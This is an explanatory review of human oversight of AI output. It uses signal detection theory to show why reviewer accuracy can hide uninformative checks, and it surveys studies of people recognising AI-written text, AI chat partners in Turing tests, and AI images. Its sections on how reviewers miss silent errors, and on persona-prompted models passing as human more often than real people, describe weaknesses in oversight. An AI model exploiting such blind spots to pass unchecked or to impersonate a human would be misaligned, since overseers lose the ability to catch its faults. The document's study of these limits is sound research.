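# Can people still check AI output by looking at it? Human detection accuracy, overconfidence and oversight

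## What does it mean for a human check to carry information?

Human review of AI output means having a person look at what an AI system has produced, such as a text, picture, diagnosis or piece of code, and decide whether to accept it. Organisations use it as a safeguard in medicine, hiring, law and many other fields. In the European Union it is partly a legal duty, because Article 14 of the AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set out a framework for such oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which reviewers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

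When there is a lot of output, reviewers usually spot-check it. They inspect a sample briefly, without redoing the work and without an answer key. A spot-check is useful only if the reviewer's verdicts differ between good and bad items. Reviewers are most commonly measured by their percentage of correct verdicts, but that percentage can be high even when their verdicts don't distinguish good items from bad ones at all. Better measures come mostly from signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in the early 1950s to study how observers make decisions from noisy evidence.

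### Machine-made, wrong or unusual

A person looking over AI output may be answering any of three questions, often without noticing which. The first is whether a person or a machine made the output, which is a provenance judgement. The second is whether the output is false, fabricated or defective, whoever made it, which is error detection. The third is whether the output is unusual, which only requires comparing it with what normally comes through.

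Judging whether AI wrote a text is different from judging whether the text is correct, because both chatbots and people can write correct or false summaries. If a language model wrote every report in a batch, someone who could perfectly identify AI writing would answer "AI" every time, and those answers would not help find the faulty reports.

Unusualness is a better clue to faults. Gaube and colleagues list departures from the expected spread of outputs among the cues a reviewer can use, along with broken domain rules and mismatches with a valid outside benchmark. But an odd output may be right, and an invented court case with an ordinary name and a plausible date doesn't look odd. A fault like this, which sets off no warning, fails no test and looks normal, is a silent error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that people who oversee AI agents and step in only at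 exceptions need a signal that separates bad actions from unusual ones.

### Hits and false alarms

Call the items that a reviewer is looking for the targets. In a provenance judgement these are the AI-made items, and in error detection the faulty ones. Two proportions then describe a set of yes-or-no verdicts:

H (hit rate) = targets flagged ÷ all targets

F (false-alarm rate) = non-targets flagged ÷ all non-targets

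When the targets are faulty outputs, the hit rate is also the catch rate. Estimating it requires some items whose true status is known. An organiser can get these by hiding known faults, called seeded errors, among real items.

A check is uninformative when H equals F. The reviewer then flags targets and non-targets equally often, so nobody learns anything from a flag or from its absence. Accuracy does not reveal this. If a share p of the items are targets,

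accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

If 5% of a workplace's outputs are faulty, a reviewer who approves everything is 95% accurate, even though H and F are both zero. A reviewer who flags everything catches every faulty output but is only 5% accurate. Both reviewers are equally useless because their verdicts don't depend on the output they are reviewing.

A high hit rate can mislead in the same way. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 96.2% of the AI-generated portraits as AI-made, but also 68.2% of the real photographs.

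The remaining calculations use two imaginary reviewers, each checking a set in which half the items are targets. Reviewer A has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, which gives an accuracy of 70%. Reviewer B has a hit rate of 54% and a false-alarm rate of 46%, which gives an accuracy of 54%. Tossing a coin would give 50%.

### Discriminability and response bias

Signal detection theory starts from a simple picture. Every item gives the reviewer some amount of suspicion. Targets give more on average, but the amounts vary, so the two bell curves overlap. The reviewer flags whatever exceeds some threshold. Two numbers then describe the reviewer, and both follow from H and F:

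d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. Discriminability, d′ (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and it is zero when H equals F. The criterion, c, measures response bias, the tendency to answer "faulty" or "AI" regardless of the item. It is zero when the threshold is midway between the curves, negative for a reviewer who flags readily, and positive for one who is reluctant to flag.

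Reviewer A has a d′ of about 1.05 and reviewer B of about 0.20. Both have a c of zero.

The separation matters because many well-meant instructions change only the reviewer's threshold. If reviewer A is told to be more suspicious and c drops to −0.5, the catch rate rises from 70% to about 85%, but the false alarm rate also rises, from 30% to about 49%, because A's ability to tell good items from bad has not changed.

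Because z is undefined at 0 and 1, researchers usually adjust rates at those extremes slightly inward. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), for instance, adds 0.5 to the count of hits and 1 to the number of targets, and does the same for false alarms. This adjustment is harmless when both kinds of item are plentiful, but it can be badly misleading when targets are few. For the reviewer who approved everything, on a sample of 5 faulty and 95 sound outputs, it gives a d′ of about 1.2, which is better than reviewer A's. The raw rates are both zero, which correctly shows that the reviewer did not distinguish faulty outputs from sound ones.

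### Bits, and confidence

Mutual information measures how much a verdict reduces uncertainty about the truth. Its unit is the bit, which is the amount needed to settle a question as open as a fair coin toss. For yes-or-no verdicts,

I = h(p × H + (1 − p) × F) − p × h(H) − (1 − p) × h(F)

where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability x. If H equals F, the first term equals the other two together and I is zero, whatever the accuracy. This is the sense in which the rubber stamp is 95% accurate and carries zero bits.

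When half the items are targets, each verdict from reviewer A carries about 0.12 bits of information, and each verdict from reviewer B about 0.005. A is only 16 percentage points more accurate than B but provides roughly 25 times as much information per verdict.

Measuring information in bits ignores the stakes. A tenth of a bit about whether a bridge will collapse may be worth far more than a whole bit about a typing error. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of a signal more broadly, as how much it could reduce a decision-maker's expected loss if used optimally. Mutual information is one case of that definition.

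Reviewers can also report how sure they are. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. For a perfectly calibrated reviewer,

share correct among verdicts given with confidence k = k

so that verdicts given at 80% confidence turn out right 80% of the time. Overconfidence is average confidence minus average accuracy, when the difference is positive. If A and B both feel 85% sure on average, A is overconfident by 15 points and B by 31.

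Good calibration does not make a check informative by itself. Reviewer B could answer "54% sure" every time, be perfectly calibrated, and still supply only 0.005 bits. Confidence helps when it varies with the item. Suppose half of A's verdicts are right 90% of the time, the other half are pure guesses, and A honestly reports which are which. A's average accuracy is still 70%, but the verdict and the confidence together carry about 0.27 bits, more than double what the verdict carries alone.

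### When faults are rare

Half the items being targets is a convenience of experiments. In working life faults may be one in twenty or fewer, and the same reviewers then look very different. The rule for updating on a flag is

odds of a fault after a flag = odds before × (H ÷ F)

A flag from reviewer A multiplies the odds by 2.3, and a flag from reviewer B by less than 1.2. For 1,000 outputs of which 50 are faulty:

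| Reviewer | Faults caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Accuracy | Chance of a fault after a flag | Chance of a fault after a pass | Bits per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 285 | 70% | 11% | 2.2% | 0.023 |
| B | 27 | 437 | 54% | 5.8% | 4.3% | 0.0009 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 95% | no flags | 5% | 0 |

Acting on B's flags is nearly the same as picking outputs at random, since 5% of randomly picked outputs would be faulty. A's flags carry some information, but about eight in nine are still false alarms. Both reviewers are far less accurate than one who flags nothing.

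This last point has an uncomfortable consequence for anyone who rewards reviewers for being right. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, treat checking as signal detection when they design tests of how well people work with an AI assistant, and the theory supplies a best threshold for any given share of faults and any given costs:

best c = (1 ÷ d′) × ln[ (1 − p) ÷ p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss) ]

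If the two mistakes are equally bad and 5% of outputs are faulty, the best c for reviewer A is about 2.8. At that setting, A would flag about one fault in ninety and almost nothing else, and would be right 95.02% of the time, compared with 95% for approving everything. A reviewer of A's ability who wants only to be right as often as possible should approve nearly everything. The midpoint threshold that A actually uses would be best if a missed fault were 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A low flag rate may therefore be a sensible response to being scored on accuracy, so it doesn't prove that a reviewer is lazy.

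### Adding reviewers together

A group of weak reviewers can be more reliable than any one of them. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the votes are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

The number of reviewers needed depends steeply on individual ability. When half the items are targets, reaching 95% accuracy by majority vote takes about 15 reviewers of type A or about 420 of type B. The number grows roughly with the inverse square of a reviewer's edge over chance, which is 20 points for type A and 4 points for type B.

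The figure of 420 assumes that reviewers are independent, meaning that, for a given kind of item, one reviewer's mistake makes another's no more likely. People who share a misconception violate this assumption. If it holds, hiring 420 people who each know very little might still be worthwhile, provided their labour is cheap.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, show how such sharing arises. In experiments with more than 3,800 people, each judge read a short story and two answers to it, one from a person and one from a GPT model, and had to pick out the AI's answer or, in another version, the human's. When the model was GPT-4, the judges relied heavily on length, taking the longer answer to be the AI's. This was a sound habit, because GPT-4 did tend to write longer answers. But when the person had written the longer answer, the same habit would mislead most of the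 judges at once, and a vote would produce a clear majority for the wrong answer. With GPT-5, the difference in length largely disappeared, so length became much less useful to all the judges at once.

A shared misconception can make a majority vote less accurate than a single reviewer. Suppose each type-A reviewer is right 90% of the time on 60% of items, but a shared misconception lowers this to 40% on the rest. Each reviewer still averages 70%. Fifteen of them voting together reach about 68%, compared with 95% if their errors were independent. With 101 reviewers, accuracy falls to 61%, and it approaches 60% as the group grows, because the majority of a large group is almost always right on the easy items and almost always wrong on the misleading ones.

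Milder dependence also weakens a panel. If the correctness of any two reviewers' verdicts correlates at only 0.1, a panel of n has about the statistical weight of n ÷ (1 + 0.1 × (n − 1)) independent reviewers, which never exceeds ten. The 420 reviewers of type B then reach about 60%. Recruiting more of them would barely raise that figure, but recruiting people who rely on different cues might.

### A judge who is reliably wrong

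Suppose a judge has a hit rate of 27% and a false-alarm rate of 73% on a set that is half targets, and so is right only 27% of the time. Each verdict carries about 0.16 bits, more than reviewer A's, even though the judge may seem worse than reviewer B, because anyone who reverses the answers is right 73% of the time. The judge's d′ is about −1.2, which is negative because the judge says "target" more often for non-targets than for targets. Verdicts on such a set carry no information when accuracy is 50%.

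Zhao and colleagues found a real case when they used GPT-4 as the judge. Asked to pick out the human's answer, GPT-4 had a d′ of −1.11. It used the right feature, length, but wrongly took longer answers to be human.

Reversed verdicts are useful only to someone who knows they are reversed. When asked to pick out the AI's answer from the same kind of pair, GPT-4 had a d′ of +0.79, so a user who had learned to invert its verdicts in one version of the task would have made them less accurate in the other. Finding out whether a judge's verdicts are reversed requires items with known answers, and the check has to be repeated whenever the task or the material changes. A reviewer working on unlabelled output has no such items and so can't use the information the verdicts contain.

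### Signal detection as an account of oversight

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied this framework to the supervision of AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. Laws and ethical guidelines call for effective oversight, meaning oversight that reliably reduces the risks of using a system. Langer and colleagues argue that this depends on reliably detecting errors, which include unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. An overseer's sensitivity is how well he or she can detect errors, and response bias is the tendency to report an error given a certain amount of perceived evidence. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect either.

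A reviewer can miss a faulty output for at least two reasons, which call for different fixes. If the reviewer could not tell it from a sound one, they need better evidence or more skill. If they had doubts but let it pass, their threshold for flagging a problem was too high, which may be due to deadlines or the trouble that raising an alarm causes.

Gaube and colleagues, including Langer and Baum, divide sensitivity into three conditions. The relevant cues must be available to the overseer, who must notice them and interpret them correctly. Zhao and colleagues similarly distinguish a failure of encoding, where the text holds no usable trace of its source, from a failure of readout, where the trace is there but the judge does not extract it. They showed that readout failures occur. A simple statistical model using features such as punctuation and typing errors told GPT-5's answers from human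 ones with 92.5% accuracy, while human judges missed much of that information. Training can help with readout failures, but it cannot help a reviewer tell from the page alone whether a smoothly written citation refers to a real article, because the information needed is in a library catalogue.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no help, some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with AI support but got no recommendation. Overall accuracy and discriminability (d′) did not differ significantly between the groups, but the threshold for accepting a theme did. People who received recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence than people working alone, with a threshold 0.19 to 0.34 units of c lower depending on the design.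 Those who explored without a recommendation had a threshold close to that of people working alone. Knowledge of the task improved discriminability but did not protect against the shift.

The participants were lay people solving word puzzles over 20 trials, so the size of the effect may be different in a hospital. Still, the mix of errors changed while the total stayed the same, and evaluating a review process by accuracy alone can miss such a change. The result is also relevant to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of seeking or weighing other evidence.

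The framework is harder to apply to unfairness than to a question such as whether a scan shows a haemorrhage, which has an answer independent of the reviewer. Whether a hiring tool's ranking is unfair depends on what counts as fair, and Langer and colleagues accept that someone must choose a standard before hits and false alarms mean anything. Under some standards, a reviewer cannot detect unfairness from a single output. Gaube and colleagues give fairness between groups as an example of something an overseer monitors across many decisions. Measurement is also at an early stage. Jakob (2026), in *Detecting Gender Discrimination*, observes that researchers have often applied the terms sensitivity and bias to judgements of discrimination only conceptually, and presents a signal-detection analysis as a first step beyond that use.

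Even plain inaccuracy can be a matter of degree. A summary may be right in substance but wrong in emphasis, and a reviewer asked whether it is faulty may want to answer "somewhat". *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) adapts signal detection theory to such cases. An item can be a target to some degree, a response can be a flag to some degree, and one verdict can count partly as a hit and partly as a miss.

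## How has people's accuracy at recognising AI-written text changed?

By 2020, untrained readers were little better than chance at telling whether a person or an AI model had written a short news article. A few years later, the same was true of live text chats. Average accuracy has had little room to fall since then, but in some experiments people now mistake the AI for the human more than half the time.

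Most experiments test readers on text from one model, using one test design. The experiments differ in the length and genre of the text, the instructions given to the model and the question readers answer, so a fall in accuracy from 60% in one experiment to 52% in another may have nothing to do with the models. The best evidence of change comes from experiments that use the same test for text from several models.

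### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a family of eight language models of different sizes, it tested whether people could recognise news articles the models had written. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020) reports that Americans read articles of about 200 words and judged whether a person or a model had written each one. Excluding "I don't know" answers, 76% of their judgements were right for articles from the smallest model and 52% for articles from the largest, which had 175 billion parameters (95% confidence interval 49% to 54%). Accuracy did not fall with every increase in model size. It was 61% for the second-smallest model, 68% for the next, between 60% and 62% for the three after that, and 55% for the second-largest.

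Readers who aren't paying attention will also score near 50%. Brown and colleagues checked for this by including a deliberately bad model, and participants were right about its articles 86% of the time. Longer articles didn't help participants recognise GPT-3's writing. With articles of around 500 words, they were right 52% of the time for the largest GPT-3 and 88% of the time for the bad model.

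Accuracy averaged 52% but varied widely between articles. Only 12% of judgements were right on GPT-3's most convincing article, a report of a split in the United Methodist Church, compared with 61% on its least convincing one. Brown and colleagues noted that average accuracy could drop below 50% if a model consistently wrote more impressively than people do.

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested whether people could tell stories, news articles and recipes written by GPT-2 or its successor GPT-3 from those written by humans. Each of 780 people read five passages, some by people and some by one of the two models. They were right 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was GPT-3. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%. The GPT-3 figure is based on 1,950 verdicts and has a margin of error of about two percentage points,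 so it is good evidence that these readers could hardly tell GPT-3's text from human writing.

These results imply that readers flagged about 48% of the GPT-2 passages as machine-written (hits) and about 32% of the human passages that appeared with them (false alarms). In the GPT-3 groups, they flagged about 35% of both the machine-written and the human passages. Discriminability (d′) therefore fell from about 0.4 to zero. Readers leaned towards answering "human" in both cases, but this bias alone could not have closed the gap between hits and false alarms.

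Clark and colleagues also asked readers to explain their judgements. In a sample of 150 answers about GPT-3, comments on form, such as spelling, grammar and style, were nearly twice as common as comments on content. Some readers took spelling mistakes as a sign of a person, while others took them as a sign of a machine. One said that AI usually has terrible grammar, although GPT-3's grammar was already good.

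In *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) asked people whether a human or an AI had written self-descriptions like those in job, dating and holiday-rental profiles. Readers were right 50% to 52% of the time. They tended to take first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human author, although these were poor guides to who had written the text. Because readers shared these habits, the researchers could predict their verdicts and select AI-written profiles that readers judged human more often than they did profiles written by real people.

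### Live conversation, from ELIZA to GPT-5

A judge can learn more from a conversation than from a page of text, because the judge can ask questions. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, then says which is the person. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run several versions of this test since 2023. They include ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges can recognise an obvious machine, which is also why Brown and colleagues included a bad model.

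Jones and Bergen's early tests used a simpler format, in which the interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 6% to 50% of games, depending on the prompt (the written instructions that tell the model how to behave). With its best prompt, the older GPT-3.5 was judged human in 20% of games, slightly below ELIZA's 22%. Real people were judged human in 66%.

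*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported that in a five-minute version the following year, interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%. Despite the paper's title, interrogators retained some ability to tell GPT-4 from people, since they judged real people to be human more often. With equal numbers of people and GPT-4, these rates would give an accuracy of 56.5% and a d′ of about 0.34.

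The format that Turing described avoids this ambiguity because the interrogator compares a person and a machine directly. If interrogators pick the machine as the human in half the games, they cannot tell it from a person. Jones and Bergen (2026) used this format with students and with workers from the online platform Prolific in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Some models received a minimal prompt, which told them to convince the interrogator that they were human and gave background on the game and recent news. Others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

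| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

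Across the two five-minute groups, GPT-4.5 with the persona won 73% of its games, so interrogators identified it correctly in 27%. Reversing their verdicts would have made them more accurate against it but much worse at spotting ELIZA.

The prompt mattered at least as much as the model. With the minimal prompt, interrogators mistook GPT-4.5 for the human in only 36% of games and correctly identified the human in the other 64%. People who review AI output at work mostly see text generated without a persona prompt, so the 73% result with a persona probably overstates how well ordinary chatbot output passes for human conversation.

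GPT-5 scored 59%, compared with 76% for GPT-4.5 among the same kind of participants, but the GPT-5 games were longer, at 15 minutes. Llama was tested in both formats, and its score fell from 65% to 56% in the longer one, so game length may explain about half of the difference between the two GPT models. Jones and Bergen couldn't test GPT-4.5 in the longer games because OpenAI had withdrawn it. Nothing in these results suggests that GPT-5 was harder to identify than GPT-4.5.

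Finnish researchers ran a similar test in May 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.2, which wrote its own persona prompt. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected people to do better than in the American studies, because Finnish is a smaller language in which everyday speech differs markedly from formal writing. In their final verdicts, judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The expected advantage did not appear, though the sample is too small to rule out a moderate ability to tell the AI from a human, or a moderate tendency to be wrong.

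The judges' reasons partly explain the result. Sixteen judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, in 23 rounds of questions. They were right in two rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. The colloquial writing usually came from the model, which was prompted to use everyday expressions and incomplete sentences. It was also prompted to match the length of the human's answer, which removed length as a cue. Zhao and colleagues had found judges relying on that cue with GPT-4.

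In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models held group discussions and judged one another. The participants sometimes mistook models for people, but traces of human authorship remained partly recognisable.

### Why 19% and 50% can mean the same thing

Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, report that people identified AI involvement in medical writing with 19% accuracy. Five researchers and educators in healthcare simulation read introductions to journal articles and classified each as wholly human, lightly edited by AI, heavily edited by AI, written by AI from a person's notes, or wholly AI. Guessing among five options gives 20%, so they did about as badly relative to chance as the readers in Clark and colleagues' experiment, who scored 50% when choosing between two options.

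A simple correction puts such results on one scale:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

On this scale, guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 1. The medical readers scored about −0.01. Brown and colleagues' readers scored 0.52 on text from the smallest GPT-3 model and 0.04 on text from the largest.

Even after the correction, the tasks aren't equivalent. A five-way accuracy score treats confusing light editing with heavy editing the same as mistaking a wholly AI-written text for a human one, which is a bigger error. Cheng and colleagues' data include 31 verdicts of "wholly human" or "wholly AI" on introductions that were in fact wholly one or the other. Eight of these (26%) were right, where guessing would give 50%. With only five readers this may be bad luck, but it differs from the five-way score, on which the same readers performed at chance.

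Accuracy also depends on whether people judge texts singly or in pairs. For a judge with no response bias, signal detection theory predicts

accuracy on single texts, half of them targets = Φ(d′ ÷ 2)

accuracy at choosing the target from a pair = Φ(d′ ÷ √2)

where Φ reverses the function z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. Reviewer A from the earlier examples, with a d′ of 1.05, is right about 70% of the time on single texts but would be right about 77% of the time on pairs. The judge's ability hasn't changed. A pair simply provides two pieces of evidence. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, found a difference in the same direction among specialists in Arabic and Russian, although the genres of text differed too.

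Genre can affect accuracy more than a new generation of models does. In an experiment by Chein and colleagues (2024, cited in Wang and colleagues), 203 people judged text from GPT-3.5. They were right 57% of the time on news and 78% on social media comments. This 21-percentage-point difference is more than twice the drop that Clark and colleagues measured between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

### Thirty studies from 2025 and 2026

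*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies of how well people recognise AI-generated text, images and voices, all published in 2025 or 2026. In 17 studies, the researchers concluded that people had not shown they could do better than chance. In six, they concluded that people had, and in the other seven they took no clear position. Accuracy across the 30 studies ranged from 28% to 100%. Ramos did not combine the results into a single estimate because the studies were so different.

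The evidence at both ends of that range is limited. The 100% comes from two poetry experts who each identified an AI-written poem. The 28% is the estimated chance that a language instructor, in a sample of 20, would correctly identify a machine translation. As Ramos reports it, this is a hit rate. Without a false-alarm rate as well, it doesn't show that the instructors did worse than chance.

Ramos also calculated confidence intervals for 34 results from the 30 studies. Only two of the 24 results for text had intervals entirely above 50%. The intervals use the number of judges as the sample size, however many texts each judge read. Two people who assessed applications to a physical therapy programme were right 97% and 99% of the time. With a sample size of two, the interval for 98% accuracy runs from about 33% to 100%, so this result doesn't count as better than chance. A study of exercise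 plans, with six judges and an accuracy of 67%, is among the 17 that found no ability. Several of these studies were too small to show whether their judges could recognise AI-written text.

The two text results above 50% come from Hungarian readers of narrative texts, who were right 66% of the time, and from a small study of conversations. In the conversation study, participants who were warned that their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who were not warned. Participants in most detection experiments get such a warning, because researchers have to ask them whether a text is AI-written. People who come across AI text without a warning may therefore be less accurate than the published figures suggest.

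Ramos searched only Scopus and screened the 1,200 most relevant of 22,541 records, so the review may have missed some studies. It also can't show a trend, because nearly every study in it used its own texts and procedure. It does support the more modest conclusion that weak performance on text was still common in 2025 and 2026 across very different kinds of writing. Accuracy for application statements, academic manuscripts and essays averaged 58%, weighted by sample size.

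A few readers can also recognise AI text well even when the group's average is near chance. In *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?* (Farrell, 2026), 69 translators read Italian short stories. Their average results were inconclusive, but 16.2% of them told the two AI-written stories from the human one. Wang and colleagues' annotators, all language-technology specialists, averaged 87.6% accuracy.

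### Are newer models harder to recognise?

People were less accurate at recognising text from GPT-3 than from GPT-2. This is consistent with AI text becoming steadily more human-like, which would make the newest and largest models the hardest to recognise, but later comparisons fit that pattern less well.

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) asked people to rate how likely it was that news texts were written by a person. The machine-written texts came from six models, ranging from small open ones with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4o. On a scale from 0 (certainly machine) to 1 (certainly human), the average rating for each model was between 0.44 and 0.55, with no significant differences between models. This suggests that even a small model could already write well enough to leave readers unsure. The study is weaker evidence of how well readers can tell human text from machine text,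 because about 98% of the texts were machine-written, leaving few human texts for comparison.

In some cases the more polished model was easier to spot. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) showed 251 people pairs of discussions, one real and one simulated by an AI model, and asked them to pick the real one. They were right 56% of the time when the model was Llama 3 70B and 66% when it was GPT-4o. The proposed explanation is that GPT-4o, which OpenAI tuned as a commercial chatbot, writes too neatly for casual online talk. Similarly, one of Wang and colleagues' specialists identified the human-written Italian news text 88% of the time against a small model adapted to Italian and 100% of the time against GPT-4o.

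In a Japanese experiment, by contrast, people mistook a newer model's text for human writing more often than an older model's. Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, showed 403 people eight comments on government policy, one by a person and one from each of seven AI systems. Of these participants, 59.3% said a human had written the comment from OpenAI's o1, compared with 44.4% for the comment from the older GPT-4o and 45.2% for the comment a human had actually written. However, each system contributed only one text, and Brown and colleagues' results show that accuracy can vary a lot between articles from the same model, so the difference may come from these particular comments rather than the two models.

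Zaitsu and colleagues also compared larger samples of each system's writing statistically, using features such as phrase patterns and function words. With these features combined, o1's texts were no closer to the human ones than GPT-4o's were, and a statistical classifier separated AI from human writing with 99.8% accuracy. So at least one o1 text seemed more human to readers, even though o1's writing was not measurably closer to human writing.

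Jones and Bergen offer an explanation for such results. Judges have no direct access to what is human, so they compare what they read with their own idea of how people and machines write. A machine can match their idea of human writing better than a particular person does, and so be judged the human more than half the time while still writing differently from people. This also explains why some interrogators took ELIZA for a human, since they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

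Accuracy falls well below 50% when a model produces the features that judges associate with people. The persona prompts asked for slang and informality, and Jakesch and colleagues selected texts that matched what their readers expected of human writing. These results may be temporary, because people's ideas about AI writing can change. Once readers associate a style of slang with chatbots, the same prompt could make a model easier to identify.

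Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) describes experiments on short stories that Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University published in *Judgment and Decision Making*. In one experiment, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, with an authorship label that was sometimes false. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that participants couldn't tell the two kinds apart and gave the highest ratings to AI stories they believed were human. Readers who expect the better story to be the human one could easily score below chance on such material.

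People can still recognise AI-written text in some settings. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read short justifications for moral and non-moral choices and judged whether a person or a language model had written them. Their accuracy was consistently above chance, though below 75%.

Tests of models released since late 2025 are hard to find, and the Finnish experiment with GPT-5.2 is small. Recent papers can also rely on older models. The newest model in Loth and colleagues' 2026 paper was GPT-4o, which also generated Cheng and colleagues' medical texts. How accurately people can recognise writing by the strongest models of 2026 is therefore largely unknown. Those models' writing still carries traces of its source, since Claude Fable 5.2 named the right laboratory for 971 of 973 texts in one test in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026).

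## How has it changed for images, voices, video and music?

People have also become worse at recognising AI-generated images. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, a study by Das for the research group Epoch AI, found that US adults identified images from early versions of Midjourney, an image generator first released in 2022, about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure was 54%.

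Viewers' ability to tell AI-generated images from real ones fell whether 54% is a hit rate or an overall accuracy, but it is close to chance only if 54% is the overall accuracy. On an even mix of real and AI-generated images, that accuracy gives a discriminability (d′) of only 0.2, the same as for reviewer B in the earlier examples. If 54% is instead the hit rate, and viewers wrongly flagged a constant 30% of real photographs, d′ fell from about 1.1 to about 0.6, and they could still tell the two kinds apart to some extent.

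Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) gathered far more judgements but did not compare generations of models. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* reports their analysis of about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 players of an online quiz, who were right 62% of the time. According to PC Gamer, the quiz drew on 350 real images and 700 from generators such as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6. If each image was equally likely to appear, a player who always answered "AI" would have scored 67%, so the 62% is hard to interpret without separate figures for real and AI-generated images. PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025) reports that the researchers think their result probably overstates people's present ability, because generators have kept improving.

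### What gives an AI-generated image away

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) examines why some AI-generated images are easier to recognise than others. It uses 749,828 judgements collected in 2024 from 50,444 visitors to a public website. The main phase used 149 real photographs of people and 450 AI-generated images of people from Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion, which are diffusion models that build a picture by gradually removing random noise.

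Participants recognised 76% of the AI-generated images and 74% of the real ones, for a d′ of about 1.35. Among those who judged at least ten images, 34% got nine or more of their first ten right, a score that only 1% would reach by guessing. These results came from difficult images. The researchers picked the AI-generated ones from more than 3,000 attempts, leaving out those that looked artificial at first glance, and their analysis excluded any image that more than 90% of people judged correctly. But people who visit a website to test whether they can spot fakes may be better at it than most.

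Kamali and colleagues randomly varied how long each image stayed on screen. People were right about 72% of the time after one second and about 77% after five, for both real and AI-generated images. More time than that improved accuracy only on the AI-generated images, where it reached 82% at 20 seconds, probably because viewers can keep looking for a flaw in a fake, but nothing in a real photograph proves that it is real. After one second, 43% of the AI-generated images fooled most of the people who saw them. This share fell to 17% at 20 seconds, and unlimited time did not reduce it further.

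Kamali and colleagues conclude that people are more accurate on more complex scenes, but their averages only partly support this. People recognised 72.7% of AI-generated portraits, 77.2% of full-body pictures and 76.2% of posed groups, but only 73.4% of candid groups, which were the most complex scenes. The pattern is clearer among the most deceptive images. About 16% of portraits were in the hardest tenth, compared with 3% of AI-generated posed groups. Portraits usually have a standard pose and a blurred background, which leave fewer places for faults to appear. Many real portraits are also retouched, which makes them look artificial.

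The Microsoft quiz seems to show the opposite, since players did best on human portraits (65%) and worst on landscapes (59%). The two results may be compatible, because all of Kamali and colleagues' images contained people. Viewers know how many fingers a hand should have but not how many branches a tree should have, so even a detailed landscape can contain little that they could recognise as wrong.

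Kamali and colleagues sorted the visible faults, or artefacts, into five types:

- anatomical, such as extra fingers or an overlong neck
- stylistic, such as waxy skin or the look of a film still
- functional, such as slack guitar strings or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket
- violations of physics, such as shadows that fall in different directions
- sociocultural, such as swimwear at a funeral.

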